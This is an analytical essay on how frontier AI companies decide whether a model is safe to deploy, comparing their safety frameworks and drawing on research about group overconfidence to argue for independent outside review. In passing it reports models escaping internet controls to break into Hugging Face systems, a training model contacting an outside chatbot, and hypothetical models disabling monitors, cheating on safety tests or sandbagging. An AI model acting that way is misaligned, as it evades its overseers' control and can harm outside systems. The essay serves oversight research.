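# Checks on small teams that decide whether an AI model is safe to deploy

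## Who decides that a model is safe, and on what evidence

Frontier companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In practice, a small group at each company decides whether a new model is safe enough to put to use. A safety team of specialists assesses what the model can do and what could go wrong, and one or two executives accept or reject the team's conclusion. They work mostly under rules that their own company wrote, and the evidence often doesn't settle whether the model is safe enough.

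The group that decides whether a model is safe can be wrong. A check is any arrangement that lets someone outside the group find, report or stop the mistake, such as an outside reviewer, a board that can refuse a release, or protection for an employee who objects. The mistakes a check has to catch depend on how the group reaches its decision.

### Frameworks, thresholds and safety cases

Each of the three companies has published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards different model capabilities require and who decides. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared early policies of this kind. It found that companies commit to testing models during training, before deployment and afterwards, and name conditions under which they would halt.

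The main tool is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards or more scrutiny. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has four. One covers models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that could take over the work of the company's entire research staff. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

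Deployment covers more than public release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. The second category includes an employee using a model to work on the company's own code. Internal deployment is such use by a company's own staff and systems, before public release or without it. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. For example, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026 got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. The model mainly involved was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

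Knowing that a model has crossed a threshold is not enough to establish whether a particular use of it is safe, so companies increasingly turn to safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. Anthropic's current policy similarly recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, whereas earlier versions prescribed fixed levels of protection. Anthropic concedes that this flexibility has a drawback, since two developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment looks like.

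### What a judgment call is

A judgment call is a decision that the available evidence and written rules do not settle, so it depends on the deciders' assessment. Measurements and applications of clear rules are not judgment calls, though all three tend to appear in the same document.

In reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone can see that this broke the rule. The company also found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic believed there was little risk that the tests had therefore seriously understated what the model could do. It may well have been right, but checking that judgment takes technical expertise.

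OpenAI's procedure uses measurement, judgment and a rule, in that order. Automated tests produce scores, for which the company sets "indicative thresholds" in advance. OpenAI then decides whether the model counts as High, using "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It does not rely on scores alone because the test may be a poor one, or the model might underperform on purpose, a behaviour known as sandbagging. Users may also find better ways to get work out of the model after release, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. If the model counts as High, the rule forbids deploying it without adequate safeguards. OpenAI must then judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It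 sets targets for individual safeguards, but gives no figure for how unlikely the harm has to be.

Adding numbers to a threshold still leaves room for disagreement. Anthropic treats its threshold for automated research as met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if progress in AI doubles in speed for reasons probably related to automation. It measures the doubling against the fastest extended progress it has seen without much help from AI. But it must also find it "plausible" that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, substantially caused the speed-up, and two informed people could look at the same curve and disagree about that.

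People can make a bad judgment call without breaking any rule. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review designed to assess whether the company followed its own procedures, not how its decisions turned out. A reviewer would catch the missed deadline but not a mistaken belief about what a model can do.

### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's main decision document is the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers every model in public use, plus any internal model that Anthropic thinks poses significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports, from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or from automated research. It must include an overall assessment of risk and a view on whether the benefits justify that risk, which is a question of values as much as evidence.

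Anthropic sets out the steps in section 3.4 of the policy. Its subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and the company will usually ask trusted outsiders for their views. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The two "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on what the company will develop or deploy as a result. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with a say in who sits on the board.

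So the board and the Trust ordinarily learn of a decision that two people have already made. The exception involves what Anthropic calls marginal risk. A company argues from marginal risk when it says its model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Such an argument can support going ahead with a model that is quite dangerous in absolute terms. If it plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, and Anthropic must publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards and how the comparison affected its conclusion.

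But somebody has to judge whether the argument played a major role, which would trigger closer oversight. The policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the duty of "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so presumably one of the two people whose approval would otherwise be enough decides whether the two of them face that oversight.

Another gap arises because Anthropic releases models more often than it publishes Risk Reports. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions based on existing assessments. The company publishes a separate analysis if a newly released model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly. For an internal model, it has 30 days to do so after concluding that the model's risks go well beyond those of earlier ones. In the next Risk Report, it must also review whether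 internal deployments that no report has yet covered still seem reasonable. This review is sensible, but by then staff may have been using the model for months.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI separates the people who recommend from the person who decides. Staff compile test results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report follows, and the group recommends deployment, more testing, or stronger protections. "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and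 the board can reverse a decision.

The group is less separate from leadership than it sounds. Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the specialists under the group who assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

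All of this comes from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, but it still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation. Under the newer document, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from cyberattacks and from loss of control. It describes its approach to harmful manipulation as early-stage. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dates back to December 2023. No successor to version 2 seems to have appeared by the start of December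 2026.

The delay matters because OpenAI appears to have decided what a Critical standard is while preparing a model for release, rather than in a revised framework beforehand. Version 2 requires the company to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, named Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and set out the safeguards the company considered necessary. OpenAI had paused training for about two weeks before the announcement. The rule was clear, and OpenAI can reasonably say that it followed it, but the hard part was deciding what the Critical standard required.

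Two documents from the autumn propose making the decision earlier in a model's development. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and scored feedback). OpenAI acknowledges that it has not yet reached that standard. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can currently make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

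OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. To move from one stage to the next, a model has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. During research, the company relies mainly on isolating and watching the model, since it does not yet trust the model's alignment. OpenAI treats the move to internal deployment as the large change in risk. From then on the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that before this move, staff test whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replay records of past programming work to see how it tends to behave. They also test how easy the model is to monitor. A model is easier to monitor if it writes out any intention to cheat in its reasoning.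 Before public release, OpenAI runs further evaluations, has outsiders test the most capable models, and reviews again the alerts that monitoring raised while employees were using the model.

These reviews fill a gap in version 2, which covered purely internal systems only if they substantially advanced the frontier or looked likely to pose a severe risk during development. But the reviews do not obviously change who makes the final decision. Much as before, the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them.

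### Google DeepMind

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff write a safety case when a model reaches one of the company's thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. The company makes the model generally available only after a corporate governance body judges the case adequate. The same version extended this kind of review to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI give the final judgment to one or two named officers, whereas Google DeepMind gives it to a committee, which is also internal.

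### Two calls from 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic had to say whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which is the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. A yes would have required the company to write an affirmative case that identified the main risks from a misaligned model and explained how it had reduced them. Anthropic said no, but added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

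The system card for Opus 4.6, the technical report that accompanied its release, shows how subjective this judgment was. The model had come close to the top of most of the automated tests, so its scores could no longer show that it fell short. Anthropic therefore relied heavily on a survey that asked 16 of its employees whether, with better tooling, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the card, none of them believed it could.

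The survey is some evidence, because the respondents knew what entry-level research at Anthropic involves and the question was close to the wording of the threshold. But 16 people is a small sample, even for a survey of one company. If one in ten employees thought the model could do the job, and Anthropic had picked its respondents at random, there would still be about a 19 percent chance (0.9 to the power of 16) that none of the 16 thought so. A larger sample would fix that, but it would still show only what Anthropic's staff believe. They could be wrong about the model, and they all work for the company that wants to release it.

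When Anthropic launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that clearly surpassed it, whether or not the model crossed the threshold for entry-level research. It published the report for Opus 4.6 along with its decision. Doing much of what the cautious answer would have required is a decent way to handle a judgment one does not trust. Two weeks after that decision, the company replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The current text no longer has a threshold at entry-level research. The argument about misalignment now has its own threshold, which covers models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive systems and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. This threshold is no easier to measure than the old one, which had become very hard to assess.

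In August 2026 the company revised a judgment in the other direction. It raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although it said that the evidence could still support the lower rating. METR has since reviewed the reasoning. Since the evidence, by Anthropic's account, was compatible with both ratings, people at the company had to use their judgment to choose between them. They chose the less flattering one, which is evidence against assuming that people inside a company will always resolve doubt in its favour. But a reader who sees only the rating would not know that the evidence also permitted another, or that the choice depended on what particular people thought wiser.

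### Why so few people decide

There are good reasons to leave such decisions to a few people. Few others understand the evidence. Some of it is secret, and should be, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a biological weapon would be useful to someone building one. A small group can also act quickly, and it is clearer who is responsible when one or two named people decide than when a committee of thirty does.

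Not all of these reasons support the arrangements companies have. Expertise is a reason to let specialists assess the model, but at Anthropic and OpenAI the specialists draft or recommend and the executives decide, so expertise is a weaker reason for who makes the final decision. Secrecy limits who can see the evidence, but apparently not to a handful of people, since Anthropic commits to sharing the final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees.

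The need for speed is a strong argument for letting a few people stop a model without wider review. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, yet halting the work took two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. Convening a board first would have added to the delay. But a release can usually wait a week, and the loss from waiting is mostly commercial. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for urgent dangers, which this argument supports. Its rule that leadership may act without the Safety Advisory Group isn't limited to urgent dangers, and covers launches as well as emergency stops.

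I think clear responsibility is the soundest of the four reasons, but it works best when people can later tell whether the decision was right.

 With judgment calls that is often impossible, because a release that causes no visible harm may have been safe or merely lucky.

The members of a small group can all make the same mistake, with no one else in a position to notice. When the OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. According to Constantin, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The kind of monitoring the company has since introduced adds roughly 20 percent to computing costs, which gives teams a continuing incentive to decide that a given model does not need it. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable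 as one called Sol, but someone still has to estimate how capable a new model is to know whether the rule applies.

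## Why a small group of experts can be too sure of itself

Calibration is the match between people's stated confidence and how often they are right. Overconfident people are right less often than their stated confidence implies. The error made by the OpenAI staff who underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face doesn't alone show that they were overconfident, because events given a 10 percent chance should still happen about one time in ten.

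### Error, excess confidence and agreement

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) divides overconfidence into overestimation (thinking you did better than you did), overplacement (wrongly ranking yourself above others) and overprecision (being too certain that your belief is accurate). Overprecision matters most for a safety team because the team's main product is a statement of how sure it is.

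Researchers usually measure overprecision by asking people for ranges. Park and Budescu (2015) describe the standard test in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*. For each of 100 unknown quantities, a person gives a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the true value. A well-calibrated person's ranges will contain it about 90 times. If only 60 do, the ranges were too narrow and the person was overconfident.

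Suppose a safety team is 90 percent sure that a model can't help a novice make a pathogen, and it turns out the model can. The team was wrong, but only a long series of similar judgments would show whether 90 percent was too high. Whether the team's members agreed with each other is a separate question. Their agreement is decent evidence if they reached the same view independently, but if they talked each other into it, the unanimous opinion of eight people might contain little more information than the opinion of whoever spoke first.

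A safety team makes too few decisions for anyone to measure its calibration well. Suppose a team is 99 percent sure that each of 20 releases is safe but is right only 95 percent of the time, so it fails five times as often as it expects. It would still have about a 36 percent chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of getting through all 20 without a failure, compared with about 82 percent for a team that was right 99 percent of the time. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence that the team was well calibrated, even if every failure were detected.

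### How many judges a team is worth

Several judges are better than one because their mistakes partly cancel, but only to the extent that the mistakes differ. Suppose that each member of a team estimates the same number, such as how much a model speeds up a research task. Let σ² be the variance of each person's error (a measure of its typical size) and r the correlation between any two people's errors. At r = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at r = 1 everyone makes the same mistake. The average of n such estimates has an error variance of

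σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m fully independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Six colleagues with r = 0.6 therefore count as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.6) = 1.5 independent judges. A seventh colleague of the same kind raises this to 7/4.6, or 1.52. However many more the company hires, the total never passes 1/r, which is 1.67. But adding one equally good outsider whose errors are unrelated to the team's raises the original six's total from 1.5 to 2.5.

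| Correlation between colleagues' errors | Six colleagues | With a seventh colleague | With one independent outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 3.18 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2.06 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.52 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.21 | 2.2 |

These figures are based on three assumptions: the judges are equally skilled, none is biased in a particular direction, and their estimates are combined with the best possible weights. At r = 0.6, those weights are 40 percent for the outsider and 10 percent for each of the six colleagues. If the company instead weights all seven equally, the total is only 1.96, and it loses more than half of what the outsider could have added.

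The assumption that the outsider is as skilled as the staff matters less than one might expect. With the best weights on each person's judgment, an outsider whose typical error was six times a colleague's would still add slightly more than the seventh colleague. The outsider's independence matters a lot. An equally skilled outsider who relies on the company's own test results will share some of its mistakes, and if the outsider's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the staff's, the total falls from 2.5 to 1.85.

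The assumption of no bias is the most doubtful. Park and Budescu point out that averaging helps when some estimates are too high and others too low. If everyone errs on the same side, averaging does not reduce the typical error. Minson and colleagues (2011) saw this with long-term dance partners, who both tended to overrate their performances. Working together made pairs' estimates more accurate in the other experiments, but it did not improve the dancers' estimates of their scores. People who build a model together and all benefit when it launches may share a similar bias.

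Nobody seems to have measured r for a safety team, so 0.6 is only an illustration. At that correlation, the 16 employees whom Anthropic surveyed about Opus 4.6 would count as only 1.6 independent judges.

People who overlook the correlation will also be overconfident, even if they are neither vain nor careless. If six colleagues with r = 0.6 treat their agreement as six independent confirmations, they will state a range half as wide as it should be. With normally distributed errors, their "90 percent" range would contain the truth only about 59 percent of the time.

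### What discussion does to confidence

In a 1989 experiment, Janet Sniezek and Rebecca Henry asked people to estimate how often each of 15 causes of death occurs in the US population. Participants worked both alone and in groups of three, and gave ranges that they were 99 percent sure contained the answer. The groups were more accurate than the individuals, but they also gave narrower ranges. According to Collins's decision-making course text, *Group deliberation*, these two effects roughly offset each other, so the groups were about as overconfident in their ranges as the individuals. Yet 98 percent of participants ranked their own group's judgments in the top half of all groups for accuracy.

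*A Comparison of Strategies for Reducing Interval Overconfidence in Group Judgments* (Plous, 1995) studied ways to correct the overconfident ranges that groups give as estimates. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) cites both experiments as evidence that groups, like individuals, are overconfident, and notes that most research on overconfidence has looked at people working alone.

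The best evidence on how discussion changes a group's judgment comes from *Wise teamwork* (Silver, Mellers and Tetlock, 2021), which studied 969 face-to-face discussions among 211 teams. Participants estimated quantities such as distances, historical dates and stock prices. Silver and Mellers describe the procedure in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton. Each person typed in an answer and a confidence rating, talked with the others for two or three minutes, and then entered a new answer. The team did not have to agree. The researchers compared the average answers before and after the discussion.

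Groups became more confident about 90 percent of the time, but more accurate only about 55 to 60 percent of the time, so at least 30 percent of the discussions made a group more confident without making it more accurate. Participants nearly always expected talking to help, and afterwards they believed that it had. Silver's explanation is that people who listen to one another start making the same mistakes. In the formula, discussion raises r, but it can also reduce each person's error, so accuracy could rise or fall.

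One reason for the extra confidence may be that people have to defend their views. *Interaction with others increases decision confidence* (Heath and Gonzalez, 1995) used three studies to test several explanations for why interaction makes people surer. The one that fitted most consistently was that people gain confidence by explaining or justifying their choices to others. The staff who draft a Risk Report or a safety case spend weeks building reasons for a conclusion, and they might end up surer of it than the evidence warrants. This is a guess, because Heath and Gonzalez did not study such documents. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat the drafters' final confidence as separate evidence.

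Extra information can also make people too sure of their judgments. In *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Plous describes a 1965 experiment in which Stuart Oskamp gave people a case history in instalments. Their confidence rose as they read more, but their accuracy barely changed.

### Information that only one member has

A group can also go wrong because its members never pool what they know. Suppose three evaluators share the same four reasons to think a model is safe, and each also has a different reason to think it isn't. Each sees four reasons for release and one against, and so favours release. Together they have four reasons for release and three against, which might justify a delay if the three are serious. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the group sees all the evidence only if its members share it.

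Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the test in 1985 with a mock election for student president. Collins reports that when every member of a group had all the information about the candidates, the groups chose the best candidate 83 percent of the time. In other groups, the researchers divided the information so that what each person saw favoured a worse candidate. Those groups rarely chose the best one, although their members together had every fact they needed.

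A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies, from 25 years of research, on groups with a "hidden profile", where the facts needed to find the right answer are split among the members. These groups were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups spent more of their time on facts everyone already knew, and they did better when they brought up more of the facts that only one member had.

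Getting everyone to speak is only part of the solution. Even outside a group, people judge new facts by the preference they already have. Experiments that isolated this effect suggest that almost half of all groups would still miss the right answer after exchanging everything they knew. People also hold back information. Collins mentions a study of more than 500 mock jury trials in which researchers never saw a juror volunteer information against their own preferred verdict.

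Hidden-profile experiments are extreme, since the experimenters arrange the facts so that the obvious choice is wrong. Nobody knows how often a safety team faces a real hidden profile, but the division of labour makes it possible. One specialist tests a model's knowledge of biology, another tries to break its safeguards, and a third reads its reasoning for signs of deception. Each may have a worry that seems too minor to raise on its own.

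### Advice from outside the group

People who have just worked out an answer together may be less willing to listen to outsiders, even though outsiders could catch mistakes that the team's members share. *The Cost of Collaboration* (Minson and Mueller, 2012) found that pairs gave significantly less weight to other people's estimates than individuals did, and that the pairs' greater confidence accounted for the difference.

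The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes an experiment in which Minson and Mueller asked 252 people to estimate nine quantities about US geography, population and commerce. Some worked alone and others discussed each question with a partner. They then saw the estimates of other individuals or pairs and could revise their own. Participants could earn a $30 bonus in each round but lost a dollar for every percentage point of error, so they had good reason to take useful advice. The pairs were slightly more accurate than the individuals at first, but not after the revisions. Individuals moved about 32 percent of the way towards the advice, and pairs only about 20 percent.

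Thomas Schultze, Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt objected in 2013 that pairs should give less weight to advice than individuals should. A pair has already combined two opinions, so a third person's estimate should get a third of the weight, while an individual should give it half. When they compared pairs and individuals with these different standards, both undervalued advice about equally.

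Minson and Mueller (2013) replied that a pair's estimate is worth less than two independent opinions. The partners in their experiment had talked before either committed to a number, and their estimates missed by 40.4 percentage points on average. The averaged estimates of two people who had worked separately missed by 34.4 points. In this data, a pair that received an individual's estimate should have given that estimate 52.9 percent of the weight, more than the third that the critics recommended.

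The reply seems right about this experiment, because the critics' calculation depends on independent judgments, which the pairs no longer had. Collaboration may not always do this much harm, since other experiments have found that discussion helps. Both sides agreed that people give too little weight to advice, whether they work alone or in pairs. If a safety team gave an independent reviewer's judgment 20 percent of the weight when 40 percent was right, the six colleagues and the outsider in the earlier example would be worth 2.14 judges instead of 2.5. That is still far better than not asking the reviewer, but any check that can only offer advice is likely to achieve less than it could.

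### Groupthink

The best-known theory of group failure is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis proposed in 1972. Janis studied American foreign policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War, and compared them with successes such as the Marshall Plan. He concluded that groups are prone to groupthink when they are close-knit and cut off from outsiders, when their leader pushes a particular view, when they have no set procedure for seeking and weighing information, and when members see little hope of finding a better option than the leader's. Such groups come to feel invulnerable, explain away warnings and put pressure on dissenters. Members keep their doubts to themselves, so everybody appears to agree.

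Members of a safety team work closely together on secret material and report to an executive who has a product to launch. The team therefore resembles the groups in this description, but the theory fits so many groups that the resemblance is weak evidence that the team will decide badly. A leader with a view and a few members who kept quiet were present in most committees that made a bad decision, but also in many that made a good one.

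The experimental support is also weak. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller reviewed the research in the 1990s and argued that there was almost no direct evidence for the full model. They called groupthink "at best, irrelevant" and complained that researchers had forced their findings into its framework. The textbook authors Collins quotes on this dispute think the truth is somewhere in between, though they too would like psychologists to move on to other models.

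Some parts of the theory are better supported than the theory as a whole. In a 2000 study, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that the more members of a group had favoured the same option before a discussion, the more strongly the group preferred information that supported it. This is a good reason to worry about a team whose members all arrive expecting to approve a model, but no reason to think that they would judge better if they liked each other less.

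### When discussion helps

Much of the evidence is more favorable to groups. In *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), people who discussed a question gave more accurate estimates than people who worked independently, despite the well-known risks of herding and free riding. Minson and colleagues found that pairs who reached a joint estimate by talking did better than pairs who only exchanged numbers. People also yielded more to their partners, and became more accurate, when they asked about the reasons behind a partner's estimate than when they explained their own.

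Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes a live experiment with a crowd of more than 5,000 people. The final analysis covered 280 groups of five, who discussed each question for about a minute and then gave a group answer. The average of four group answers was closer to the truth than the average of 1,400 individual answers. This supports both discussion and keeping groups apart, since the four groups had not talked to each other. A company with 20 qualified people might learn more from four separate panels than from one large meeting.

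Silver and colleagues found that groups typically listen to their most confident members. Discussion tended to improve a group's answer when those members were also the most accurate, and was more likely to make it worse when they weren't. The researchers could predict whether discussion would help from the answers and confidence ratings that people gave beforehand.

People tend to be confident when others agree with them, whether or not they are right. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired participants who never met and took the more confident one's answer. This beat the better of the two individuals on questions that most people got right, but did worse on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat (2015) found that real discussion similarly strengthened whatever tendency the individuals already had.

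Collins distinguishes tasks with a demonstrable answer, such as working out a hidden rule in a card game, from judgment tasks, in which nobody can prove an answer correct at the time. When the answer is demonstrable, one person who sees it can convince everyone else. A safety team sometimes faces such tasks, for instance when a member finds a bug that invalidates a test. But on a judgment call, the member who is right has no proof and has to rely on persuasion.

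Even so, groups can learn to make this kind of judgment well. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored a tournament in which university-based teams forecast geopolitical events. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that working in teams and training in probability each improved forecasters' calibration. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy over three years. The forecasters gave explicit probabilities on hundreds of questions and later learned the outcomes.

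### Specialists under commercial pressure

Most of these experiments used general-knowledge questions and short conversations between people with little at stake. Members of a safety team are specialists who spend weeks on a decision and know that a mistake could kill people, so it would be reasonable to expect them to do better.

Experts probably do make smaller errors than novices, but McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found them about as overconfident. The study asked information technology professionals and students questions about the technology industry and the students' university. For each question, they gave a range they were 90 percent sure contained the answer. In such tests, people's ranges typically contain the answer only about half the time. The experts' best guesses were closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower,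 so they missed the answer about as often as the novices' ranges did. Both groups wrongly expected the experts to be much less overconfident. An executive who relies on a specialist's stated certainty could easily make the same mistake.

Groups of financial analysts can be overconfident too. Park and Budescu describe a study in which 59 analysts at an Asian brokerage firm forecast financial quantities one to three months ahead, giving ranges meant to contain the true value 90 percent of the time. When the researchers averaged the low ends and the high ends of the analysts' ranges, the combined ranges were still too narrow, even for groups of 20. When they instead took the lowest low and the highest high from each group of 20, nearly every combined range contained the true value, but the ranges were too wide to be much use.

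Trial lawyers may have the incentives closest to a safety team's, since they are experts who assess cases they also want to win. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Loftus and colleagues, 2010) asked 481 American lawyers for the minimum result they hoped to achieve in a coming trial and how likely they were to achieve it. The lawyers were overconfident overall, and the more experienced ones were no better calibrated. Asking some of them to think of reasons they might fall short didn't help.

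*Testing Best Practices to Reduce the Overconfidence Bias in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (Ferretti, Guney and colleagues, 2016) describes overconfidence as remarkably resistant to correction, but notes that weather forecasters, who get feedback almost daily, are very well calibrated. A safety team can get similar feedback on some predictions, such as a model's score on a test or whether outside attackers will break a safeguard within a month. It can't get much feedback on whether a release was safe. A team could therefore become well calibrated about test scores but remain badly calibrated about catastrophes, though the practice would surely be better than none.

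Direct evidence about people who build AI is thin. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who did some tasks with AI tools and others without. They expected the tools to make them 24 percent faster. Afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19 percent. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but it still matters that skilled people misjudged the effect of AI on their own work. They tended to err in the same direction, so asking more of them would not have made their average estimate accurate. These were software developers, not a safety team, and no frontier company appears to publish a record comparing its safety team's forecasts with what happened.

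None of the laboratory studies shows how commercial pressure affects a group's judgment. Minson and Mueller paid people to be accurate, whereas a frontier company's staff also gain when a model launches on time. Such pressure would probably push everyone's errors in the same direction, so averaging their judgments wouldn't cancel the errors out. But safety specialists may have chosen the job because they worry about AI, and their shared bias could be towards caution. The evidence on lawyers suggests that a stake in the outcome doesn't make experts careful, but it may not apply to safety reviewers, who are hired to look for reasons not to proceed, as lawyers are not.

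One small experiment suggests that people assess someone else's judgment more accurately than their own. Lyon, Fidler and Burgman (2012), in *Judgement Swapping and Aggregation*, asked 22 philosophy students and faculty to give 30 ranges each as answers to questions, and to rate their confidence in each range. Each participant then rated another person's ranges without seeing that person's confidence ratings. People were overconfident by 23.7 percentage points about their own ranges but by only 9.4 points about someone else's. This improvement may depend on participants having worked through the same questions themselves first. In earlier experiments that Lyon and colleagues discuss, people who assessed an answer without first considering alternatives were sometimes more overconfident than the person who gave it. A reviewer who only reads a company's finished argument could likewise be more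 overconfident than the company.

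## What makes a check independent and effective

An outside reviewer who makes different mistakes from the safety team can improve the team's judgment a lot, but only if the reviewer sees the evidence and someone acts on the findings. Five questions help determine whether a check can work.

### Five questions

In each of these invented cases, an outside reviewer assesses a new model under an arrangement that fails on one question and passes the other four.

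- What can the checker see? The company shows the reviewer its finished safety report but not the test logs. She approves the release without learning that the model switched off a monitoring tool in several tests.
- Is the checker free of ties to those checked? The reviewer sees everything, but he hopes the company will hire him next year. The results are ambiguous, and he reads them generously.
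- May the checker speak publicly? The reviewer blocks a release because the model has learned to cheat on a widely used safety test. Her contract forbids her to say why, so other companies go on trusting the test.
- Can the checker delay or stop the decision? The reviewer publishes a detailed warning two weeks before the launch, and the company launches on schedule.
- Does the check come before the decision? The reviewer can order the company to withdraw a model, but he starts work only after its release. A month later he finds that it helps people make a toxin. Withdrawing the model doesn't take back the answers they have saved.

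Adding the answers up into a score would be a mistake, because how much one matters can depend on another. A reviewer who sees nothing useful will use a veto poorly. Lacking a veto matters less if the reviewer can publish, because a company may prefer a delay to explaining why it ignored a public warning. But this only works if customers, journalists or governments care about the warning.

Whether a review happens early enough depends on which decision it is meant to inform. A review that finishes a week before launch is early enough to protect customers but too late for risks that arise during internal deployment.

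Reviewers' freedom to publish can differ between reviews of the same company. Anthropic's policy lets its formal external reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the company treated them. But a shorter review by three METR staff, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), reports that Anthropic could veto or redact it, though the company made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. That review covered models from July and came out in November, too late to affect the original decisions about them.

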